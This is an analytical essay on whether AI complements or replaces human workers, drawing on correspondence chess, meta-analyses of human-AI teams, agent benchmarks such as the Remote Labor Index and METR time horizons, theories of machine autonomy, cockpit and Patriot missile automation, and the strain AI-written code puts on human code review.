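If people can still improve on a chess computer's play, it should be in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how little they can still add. Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence championship with a score of +12, meaning twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with +2, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. As late as 2017, Edwards could prepare moves that the programs of the time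 had missed. In one game of the world final, he worked out a long plan to force an opponent's pawn forward, but the next step would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, which makes the game a draw under the rules. By 2025, about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments ended in draws, according to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025).

The draws show that one well-equipped player hardly ever beats another, but not how a player with a program would do against the same program running alone on the same hardware, which is the comparison that matters. Programs may now play so close to perfectly that no partner, human or machine, can add much. Either way, the human advantage that people could measure in 2008 has gone at ordinary speeds, and at slow speeds it no longer wins many games. In a later book, which Collins reviews in *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking*,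 Kasparov called the whole period of competition between people and machines "a tiny dot on the historical timeline".

Chess is an unusually easy case for this view. The rules fix the goal for the whole game, and both sides can see the whole position. Chess resembles the manufacturing jobs that Bradshaw and colleagues exempted from their fifth myth. Even in chess, machines displaced people gradually and only in some respects. Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities* describes a study of 3,281 chess competitions, which found that AI replaced some of players' abilities and complemented others.

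### Experiments on people working with AI

A person working with an AI system can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, warn that chess researchers who show that AI helps a player have not shown that the pair beats the machine alone. The distinction also matters in other fields, and two large analyses of published experiments compare the pair with both the person alone and the AI alone.

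In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone collected experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the results. The effects below are in standard deviations, so +0.5 means the combination did better by half the typical spread in scores.

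| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effects from 106 experiments | 1,955 effects from 420 papers |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Combination compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people did better on average with AI than without it, but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was stronger alone. The fall from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that adding people has become more harmful. The uncertainty ranges overlap, the studies are almost entirely different, and the second figure shrinks to −0.20 without its outliers. The second figure also depends on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because few experimenters tested the AI alone.

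The 2024 average combines opposite results for two kinds of task. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better partner (−0.27). In creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as text or an image, it did better (+0.19). The 34 effects for creation tasks were too few to rule out a true average of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks combine inspiration, which a person can supply, with routine filling-in, which AI can do at least as well. In a decision task, the person and the AI usually each produce a complete answer, and then someone has to choose between them.

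The result depended even more on which partner was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (+0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This is close to what the substitution view predicts. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, there should be more tasks where it does better alone than with a person.

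The newer analysis partly fits that prediction. Generative AI alone beat people alone by a wider margin in decision tasks than in creation tasks, where the two performed similarly. But results varied so much between studies that neither average reliably predicts how AI and people would compare in a particular job, such as medical diagnosis. A hospital would need to test doctors alone, the AI alone and the two together on its own kind of cases.

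Vaccaro and colleagues note that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation, and then the useful comparison is between the human-AI combination and the person alone. Those are reasons to keep people in the work even when the AI would perform better alone.

### Whole projects without a human partner

Most of these experiments used short tasks. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index to test whether an AI agent can do an entire freelance job. It contains 240 projects in areas such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100.

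The agent receives the client's brief and input files and has to produce the finished work. Three evaluators then compare the result with what the professional delivered. They judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work, and whether it fulfils the brief at least as well as the professional's. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

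In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often handed in poor or incomplete work, and sometimes files that would not open. A typical failure was a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data displays.

By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, more than sixteen times the 2025 score. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports this figure for the company's newest model, 17.9% for the version before it, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This rise happened within thirteen months, so the 2025 score was poor evidence that whole-job automation was far away.

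The critics can object that the index leaves out the work they care about most. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with the client or work in a team, and checked that each brief contained enough information to finish the job. They acknowledge that an agent could score 100% and still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out. The index therefore measures taskwork with most of the need for teamwork removed. Still, these were real jobs that clients had paid for, which is good evidence that much professional work can be packaged as self-contained briefs. Whether an agent needs a human partner to do the job is a separate question from whether the agent and the client still depend on each other.

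Research is a harder test, because nobody can fully specify a discovery in advance. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and left all the mathematical choices to the model. Its first 650 ideas failed. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. It found a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis.

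Sumner's other contributions were mostly messages such as "keep going". According to Anthropic, these seem to have helped Claude get past its initial doubt that it could make progress. Sending them required no mathematics, and a short program could have done it. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the result, and two of the company's mathematicians examined it. The example matters to the substitution view because the people involved supplied none of the ideas.

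### Bad design or a redundant person?

The critics reply that poor combined performance in the experiments may only show that someone designed the joint work badly. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision, which is roughly the accept-or-reject arrangement Woods warned about in 1985. Vaccaro and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and call for better ways of combining people and AI.

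This reply has some support. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. On average, those combinations did better than either partner alone (+0.22), but the experiments yielded only four effects, far too few to rely on. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour also did better than the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to investigate further, because the studies differed in other ways that might explain it.

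If every disappointing result counts as bad design, however, no experiment could show that a person was redundant. A fair test would keep the same people and the same AI and compare at least three arrangements: the AI alone, the usual arrangement of a person reviewing the AI's answers, and one designed around what each needs from the other. If the third beats the AI alone, the usual arrangement was the problem. If the best design only matches the AI because it teaches people not to change the AI's answers, the person is redundant for that task.

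The result would be more convincing if the test were also run with a second program in the person's place, given the same time and computing power. The amateurs who won in 2005 had three computers, so part of their advantage may have come from comparing machines. Repeating the test with each new generation of AI would also help. If the team still won, but by less than the year before, the result would support the critics for now but suggest that the substitution view could later prove right.

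Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, come close to this test with simulated chess teams. Each team paired Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between their moves. With members of similar strength, the teams differed only in their manager. A score of 1 means winning every game, and a draw counts as half a win.

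| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| A strong chess program, choosing between the two | 0.50 at best |
| A program trained to recognise when each member does better | 0.54 |
| An idealised manager that can simulate the opponent's replies | 0.80 |

This supports the critics, since the same two members did much better or worse depending on how the team chose between them. But the strong chess program managing the team would have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves instead. There is little reason to keep a team when its manager can do that well alone.

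Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired Maia with stronger and stronger versions of Leela. With the strongest version, neither of the realistic managers could make the team better than Leela alone, though the idealised one still could. Maia had some good moves to offer, but the realistic managers couldn't identify them. A human partner in Maia's position would be redundant until someone builds a better manager.

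The simulated partners also could not communicate, so the experiment left out most of what the critics mean by joint activity. Maia could not explain a move, and Leela could not query Maia about the position. If real people and a stronger AI could question each other and explain their choices, and the AI still did better alone, the critics would find it much harder to dismiss the result as a product of bad design.

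## Is autonomy a property of the machine or of its situation?

Bradshaw and colleagues question what it means to say that machines are becoming more autonomous, as people who expect machines to take over whole jobs usually do. Three of the seven myths they describe are about autonomy itself: that it is a single quantity, that builders can add it as a component, and that some machines simply have it.

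### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Self-sufficiency and self-directedness match two everyday senses of "autonomy". A person who can live without help is *autonome* in French, and an autonomous region governs itself.

Self-sufficiency and self-direction are easy to confuse, even for specialists. Bradshaw and colleagues classify an earlier proposal, that a machine is autonomous if it generates its own goals, as a claim about self-sufficiency. But choosing one's own goals sounds at least as much like self-direction.

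They plot the two qualities on a graph, with self-sufficiency running from left to right and self-directedness from bottom to top. Each corner has its own problem:

| Corner | Self-sufficiency | Self-directedness | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | Low | Low | People have to do or direct most of the work |
| Under-reliance | High | Low | People don't let the machine do what it can |
| Over-trust | Low | High | The machine acts freely in situations it can't handle |
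| Not well understood | High | High | People can't tell what the machine is doing or will do next |

The designer's task is to give the machine more freedom only as it becomes more capable, moving it up the diagonal from the first corner to the last. Even at the last corner, the designer has to make the machine understandable to the people who work with it.

Bradshaw and colleagues use NASA's early Mars rovers as their example of under-reliance. The rovers could do more on their own than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a failure would have been so expensive.

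NASA's caution may have been right. Suppose a machine fails at one task in a hundred, and a supervisor would prevent every failure. Supervising each task is worth paying for if it costs less than a hundredth of the damage a failure would do. Hardly anyone would pay to supervise a robot vacuum cleaner that occasionally gets stuck under a sofa, but a rover that nobody can reach to repair could justify a whole team. It can therefore make sense to give two equally capable machines very different amounts of freedom, and the graph has no axis for the damage a failure would do. Bradshaw and colleagues recognise that people restrict machines when errors could be disastrous, but they don't show that NASA was too cautious.

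### The thermostat and the Navy SEAL

The third and fourth myths lead Bradshaw and colleagues to a stronger claim, that autonomy is "an idealized characterization of observed or anticipated interactions" between the machine, the work and the situation, rather than a discrete property of a system or a kind of technology. On this view, "this system is autonomous" is incomplete unless the speaker names the task and the conditions, just as "this key fits" is incomplete unless the speaker names the lock.

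A thermostat at home does its small job without help or supervision, so it rates highly on both self-sufficiency and self-directedness. But its designers didn't plan for it to work outdoors in Antarctica. If someone installs it there and it stops working properly, its self-sufficiency has fallen, but its self-directedness hasn't changed, because nobody is supervising it. Although nobody has altered the thermostat, it has moved into the over-trust corner of the graph.

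The other example is a Navy SEAL, whom most people would call highly autonomous. A SEAL depends on the rest of the team for work that no individual can do, and the team depends on the wider Navy and on other units nearby. Whether a SEAL is autonomous therefore depends on the activity. A SEAL may be able to do one part of a raid alone, but by the critics' later definition of independence, nobody is independent for the raid as a whole.

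### Comparing, buying and moving machines

Imagine two drones that inspect bridges. In calm weather, the first completes 95% of its inspections without help and the second completes 80%. In strong wind, the first completes 40% and the second 75%. If a share *w* of the inspections take place in strong wind, their overall success rates are:

- First drone: 95 − 55*w* per cent
- Second drone: 80 − 5*w* per cent

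The two drones perform equally well when *w* is 0.3. In a sheltered valley, where one inspection in ten is windy, the first drone is better (89.5% against 79.5%). On a coast where half are windy, the second is better (77.5% against 67.5%). Moving the first drone from the valley to the coast lowers its performance by 22 percentage points, even though it has developed no fault.

The buyer must therefore supply *w* before anyone can say which drone is more self-sufficient. *w* depends on the buyer's bridges and a weather station can measure it, so this comparison is much easier than weighing self-sufficiency against self-directedness.

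The Defense Science Board had complained that competing definitions of autonomy confused the officers who buy equipment, and that most of these definitions treated autonomy as "a widget or discrete component". If the relational claim is right, a buyer should ask how often the machine succeeds at specific tasks under specific conditions, and how much help people gave it during the tests. The standard for driving automation already calls for manufacturers to state operating conditions. This is harder for an army because it can't list its future conditions, so it has to test more widely and expect some surprises.

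The widget myth is partly true, however. An autopilot that works in many kinds of aircraft gives each of them a real ability, and a buyer can reasonably pay for it. But the autopilot doesn't come with permission to use that ability or with the conditions it needs to work.

### Relative properties can still belong to the machine

Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at around 70°C on top of Everest. Chemists still treat the boiling point as a property of water, and plot how it varies with pressure. In the same way, the success rates of the two drones in calm and windy weather are facts about the drones. Each machine has a profile of success rates for every task in every set of conditions, and the situation determines which rate applies. So a rating may need its conditions stated, but self-sufficiency can still be a property of the machine.

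The claim is stronger for self-directedness, because a machine's freedom to act depends on its arrangement with the people around it. If an operator starts requiring approval for every action, the machine becomes less self-directed even though its abilities stay the same.

The argument against the fourth myth also sets a very high standard for autonomy, since no person or machine is competent at everything. But machines, like people, differ greatly in how many things they can do. A thermostat does one thing well. A machine that succeeds at most of a wide range of tasks has something worth calling general ability, even if it fails at others. The wider the range, the less a buyer has to specify. "Office work with a clear written brief" is still a condition, but it covers much more than a range of room temperatures.

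A single number gives a buyer most of the information they need about such an ability if machines that manage hard tasks nearly always manage the easier ones too, but it leaves out too much if their strengths are patchy.

Some philosophers define autonomy in a way that depends much less on the task. Wheeler's *Autonomy* describes Margaret Boden's account, in which an agent is more autonomous if its own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, if it generated those mechanisms itself, and if it can reflect on them and change them. A simple thermostat rates at or near zero on all three, whether in a house or in Antarctica.

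Boden's account suits the question of whether a machine could have purposes of its own, though Wheeler thinks a fully autonomous agent would also need to form and revise its own life plan. For self-driving cars and similar systems, Wheeler uses a weaker sense of autonomy, in which people hand over significant control to a machine within its "domains of operation". Autonomy in this sense depends partly on the machine's situation.

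### What measurements of AI agents capture

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do alone is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave AI agents the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's o3 model, it was about 110 minutes.

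METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time horizon is therefore not the length of time an agent can work by itself, though people often read it that way. It measures self-sufficiency rather than self-directedness, because the agents work without human help in every test, and a good result doesn't show how much freedom anyone would give them at work.

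METR's time horizon measurements also depend on the tasks used. Most of these tasks are self-contained, clearly specified software work that a program can score. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Even within software, a single time horizon leaves out large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most of these tasks, the result depended on the task rather than on luck.

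Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian still gives each system a single time horizon, and these revised estimates predict results better than the original ones. This suggests that the systems have a general ability at this kind of work, which a single number can partly capture.

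Results are more mixed when the work is more varied. In November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress continued on work a computer can check. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

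OpenAI's figures for its own research work vary by task too. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with an estimated horizon of eight hours would have a horizon of only about fifteen minutes on the company's own work.

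Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are wrong. They may instead be roughly right for benchmark tasks but a poor guide to a company's work, which often depends on background knowledge and may include tasks nobody could complete. Either way, a gap this large supports the relational claim much better than the thermostat example does, because it shows what can go wrong when people apply a measurement from one setting to another.

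Measures of real work can also mix the agent's ability with human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, so those successes were the joint work of person and agent. OpenAI's own account from September 2026, *Research acceleration*, reports a large rise in what its agents can do. It also describes an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people set the priorities and judge the results.

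Usage studies come closer to measuring self-directedness. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Even self-directedness is hard to measure on a single scale when the users who give an agent more freedom in advance also intervene more as it works.

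Anthropic also measured the length of each turn, meaning how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Because this growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

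This is under-reliance again, but turn length is weak evidence for it. A faster model does the same work in shorter turns, and a more ambitious project may lead to longer ones. Anthropic has somewhat better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Whether people should supervise it less still depends on how much harm its remaining failures would do.

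In another part of the study, Claude scored nearly a million agent actions for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working averaged 8.0, and moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9. Like the thermostat, the agents doing the routine checks had a lot of freedom in a simple job. The score measures independence from instructions rather than ability. Anthropic calls autonomy "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", shaped by the model, the user and the product, which is very close to what Bradshaw and colleagues wrote in 2013.

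### Capability and reliance on others

Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, try to make these ideas precise. They start with everything that could happen when a machine runs its program from any starting point within a time limit, and call this its behaviour potential. The part that reaches the goal is its success potential. Dividing the second by the first gives a measure of how little the machine needs help:

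fulfilment = size of success potential ÷ size of behaviour potential

A thermostat that only has to keep a room cool always succeeds if it has a strong enough air conditioner and enough time. Its fulfilment is 1, but its behaviour potential is tiny. It needs no help because it has little to do. Bradshaw and colleagues' concept of self-sufficiency doesn't distinguish needing little help from being able to do a lot.

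Both measures describe a particular machine, but neither can be calculated until someone specifies the goal, the starting points, the time limit and how the world behaves. Goodrich and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to cross a grid and often slipped in the wrong direction. The robot's fulfilment was higher with 60 steps than with 40, although its program and its chance of slipping were the same.

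They also define levels of autonomy. One robot is at a higher level than another only if it succeeds in every case where the other does, and in at least one more, so some pairs of robots can't be ranked. In one comparison, a robot program reached the goal far more often than another but failed in one trial where the other succeeded, so neither was at a higher level. This definition avoids inventing a ranking where none exists, but it is too strict for most buyers, who would accept failure in one case in return for success in many more.

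Under this definition, a robot's level of autonomy rises when a person helps it navigate, because it can then succeed in more cases. Few people would call a robot more autonomous for relying on someone. But Goodrich and colleagues also count how much the person's other work suffers from having less attention, which most scales leave out. In their illustrations, when a robot can do everything alone, the pair does best if the person leaves it alone. When it can't, a robot that asks before acting may succeed most often, but one that acts and then reports may be better for the pair because it takes less of the person's attention.

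Self-directedness fits less easily into this scheme. Goodrich and colleagues argue that a self-directed machine must have some program for choosing goals, and that the same measures apply to that program. The measures can then be used to assess how well the machine chooses, but not whether anyone has given it permission to choose.

### Automation and human control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, puts automation and human control on separate axes. The usual levels of automation imply that more automation means less human control, but Shneiderman wants designers to aim for a lot of both, especially in complex tasks that people don't yet understand well. For example, a surgical robot can give surgeons finer control over an incision.

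Airbags are an exception. They have to act before anyone could intervene, so they need high automation and little human control. Playing the piano calls for the reverse, since people want to do it themselves. Automation and human control can also both be excessive. Boeing's designers believed that an automatic system on the 737 MAX could not fail, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control is dangerous as well, which is why aircraft have a lock that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust in flight.

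The two graphs disagree about the surgical robot. It is very capable and has little freedom, so Bradshaw and colleagues' graph would put it in the under-reliance corner, while for Shneiderman it is close to ideal. Shneiderman seems right about this case, because a surgeon doesn't want the robot to decide where to cut. Low self-directedness is a fault only if more freedom would improve the result. But "human control" covers several things, and a person can have some without the others. A lift passenger, for example, chooses the floor and can press the emergency button but can't control the speed.

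Lifts also illustrate Shneiderman's point that computers can take over more of a task once its conditions become standard. A lift needs little intelligence because it runs in a shaft. Engineers can therefore make a machine more self-sufficient by improving it or by simplifying its surroundings, and the second may be cheaper.

Shneiderman cites the seven myths with approval and shares the critics' dislike of levels, but rejects their remedy. In reply to Johnson and colleagues, Shneiderman writes that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners" and should support people's work as tools do. The relational claim can't settle that disagreement, because it also applies to tools. A hammer isn't a teammate, even though how well it works depends on the job and the person holding it.

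## Does automating one task leave the rest of the work unchanged?

People have to adapt their work to a machine, whether they treat it as a tool or as a teammate. The sixth of the seven myths is that a more autonomous machine can take a person's place in a task, or multiply what the person can do, without changing the rest of the work.

Bradshaw and colleagues think an outsider can easily make the mistake of assuming that automating one task leaves the rest of the work unchanged, because the outsider sees only that people finish sooner with the machine's help. The people doing the work know that the task has changed. Writing an essay on a computer is usually quicker than writing it with a pencil, but it requires different skills and may have to stop when the power fails. Someone with a household robot does less housework, but has to set the robot's goals, watch its progress and step in when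 it goes wrong.

### The substitution myth

The substitution myth, as Christoffersen and Woods describe it, is false because people often get something from one task that they need for another. Suppose a shopkeeper counts the stock by hand each week and, while counting, notices damp boxes and goods that nobody buys. A scanner can count faster and more accurately, but the shopkeeper then has to keep it working, look into figures that seem wrong, and find another way to notice the damp.

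Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, use this point to argue against dividing work by comparing what people and machines do best. They argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because people have to change their skills and routines. They want designers to ask instead how to make people and machines "get along together".

An employer can count the hours people spend supervising a machine, so "qualitative" goes too far if it means that nobody can measure these effects. Those hours largely determine whether the machine is worth having. Current methods of modelling a system let engineers replace a person with a machine and change nothing else. As a practical first step, *Detecting Occurrences of the "Substitution Myth"* proposes a template that includes the work of supervising the machine.

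### Promised benefits and observed effects

Bradshaw and colleagues took their table of promised and actual effects from a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings. Its eight promises fall into four groups:

| Promise | What happened in practice |
|---|---|
| **Less work.** The machine does what people did and frees them for other things. | People's roles change. They get new mental work, often at the wrong times, and their organisation demands more of them. |
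| **Less to watch.** The machine directs attention to the right answer, and people need only the feedback they had before. | People have more activities to keep track of and need new kinds of feedback. |
| **Less skill and fewer mistakes.** People need to know less and make fewer errors. | People need new knowledge and may lose the context for their decisions. New errors arise when people and machines fail to coordinate. |
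| **Independence and flexibility.** The machine works by itself and can be used in many ways. | The machine has to work with people and other machines. Its many options and modes create new ways to fail. |

The right-hand column has no numbers. A designer can use it as a list of problems to look for, but it doesn't show how often they occur or whether they outweigh the benefits.

The law of stretched systems explains part of the first row. If a new program lets a clerk process a claim in half the time, the law predicts that the employer will assign more claims rather than send the clerk home early.

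The law is too strong as a claim about "every system". An office that pays 200 employees once a month gains nothing by paying them twice, so a faster payroll program saves hours there. The office may well find the payroll clerk something else to do, as a defender of the law could reply, but that is the employer's choice, and an employer can decide otherwise.

### Automation surprises in the cockpit

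Much of the evidence behind the table comes from airliners. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how pilots worked with the flight management system, a computer that can fly an aircraft along a route the pilots have entered. They were interested in automation surprises, when the system does something its users didn't expect or can't explain.

They first sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and got 135 replies. Pilots described specific occasions when the system had surprised them. In 38 reports, the problem was how it planned and flew a climb or descent, and in 28 it had changed modes without a command. Another 54 reports concerned data the computer would not accept, often because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software.

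In one of these incidents, air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but left 31,000 in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. By the time the pilots worked out why, they had passed that point. They started the descent themselves, and the computer then dropped the aircraft at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, setting off an alert at air traffic control.

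Sarter and Woods next watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft. The crews soon mastered the standard procedures, but at the end of their training many pilots still had trouble with unusual situations. For example, a pilot might be able to describe what the automatic throttle does in a normal takeoff but be unable to apply that knowledge to a takeoff that went wrong.

Finally, they put twenty pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience with the aircraft, and six were about to finish their training. Fewer than six of the twenty had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, but more than fourteen had difficulty with each of seven less familiar ones.

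One task was abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed, a pilot who pulls the throttles back must also disconnect the automatic throttle, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen of the twenty pilots left this step out when they described what they would do. Later in the flight, the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display that showed the change.

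Sarter and Woods link these results to Earl Wiener's idea of "clumsy automation", which helps most when people have little to do and adds work when they are busiest. A pilot has time to program a descent during the cruise, but may have to change it near the airport, when other aircraft are close by and controllers are giving instructions.

These studies are good evidence that the computer required new knowledge and that experienced pilots often lacked some of it, but they aren't evidence that the old cockpits were better. Sarter and Woods chose the test events because earlier pilots had found them hard, so sixteen out of twenty isn't a failure rate for ordinary flying. They also had no comparison group of pilots in older aircraft, who presumably had gaps in their knowledge too. They accept that automation had made flying more precise and efficient.

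### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, a case that shows the same change in a job where a mistake can kill. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley explains how the crews' work had changed. Hawley is a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, and has also written papers with the critics.

In semi-automatic mode the Patriot fires only when an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where objects are harder to identify, and when the Army first deployed it, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement, so crews switched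 to automatic mode, and the Army gained great confidence in that mode.

The crew's main task was now to watch for a rare mistake and catch it in time. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the 2003 losses described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

In the first loss, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew fired on it in self-defence, as the rules allowed. Commanders then wanted a second check before any further shot, so they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so it couldn't fire.

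In the second loss, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

The second loss is more instructive because the commanders' precaution helped cause it. In a manual system, a person can give the order to get ready without giving the order to fire. Automatic mode had joined the two steps, so an order to get ready was now also an order to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

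The effects also spread to people who never operated a Patriot. Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, cited by We Are The Mighty, reports that many allied pilots feared the Patriot more than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get approval before a ballistic missile lands, so the rule largely defeated the purpose of the system.

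Hawley had warned about this kind of failure in an unpublished 1992 paper. He reports that one of the Army's investigators later thought the paper had predicted everything that happened. A prediction eleven years in advance is better evidence than an explanation afterwards, although we have only Hawley's account of how well it matched events. Two losses are also too few to separate the effect of automation from those of radar interference and poor training.

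Hawley doesn't conclude that the Army should have done without automation. When many ballistic missiles arrive at once, a crew that insists on managing each engagement will be overwhelmed. Such an attack requires automation, and the Army can choose only how well to train the people who supervise it.

### AI and the queue for review

Both cases are old and concern what happens when something goes wrong. AI coding tools provide much more evidence about ordinary work.

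In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally check before the author merges it into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Over the last year of that period, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44.

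Some of the rise might have happened without AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with their colleagues' output in the same months, and estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Other methods give smaller estimates, so it is less certain how much AI raised output than that it did.

The work of reviewing code also grew. The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

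Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and its reviewers can check 25, so writing is the bottleneck. AI then doubles the writing to 40 changes a week, but the reviewers can still check only 25. The team now releases 25 changes a week, a gain of 25% instead of 100%, and the other 15 join a queue. After ten weeks, 150 changes are waiting, which would take the reviewers six weeks to check.

The team can respond in several ways. It can spend 60% more time on reviews. It can shorten each review, for example from two hours to 75 minutes. Or it can let 15 changes a week through without a human check, perhaps after an AI has reviewed them.

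The company in the study came to rely mostly on AI to review pull requests. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The company also had 310 pull requests for every 100 it had before, so the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

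The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring. But this measure would miss code that works now and is hard to maintain later, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out that problem. Because there were more changes, each developer also had about 1.4 times as many reversals to deal with.

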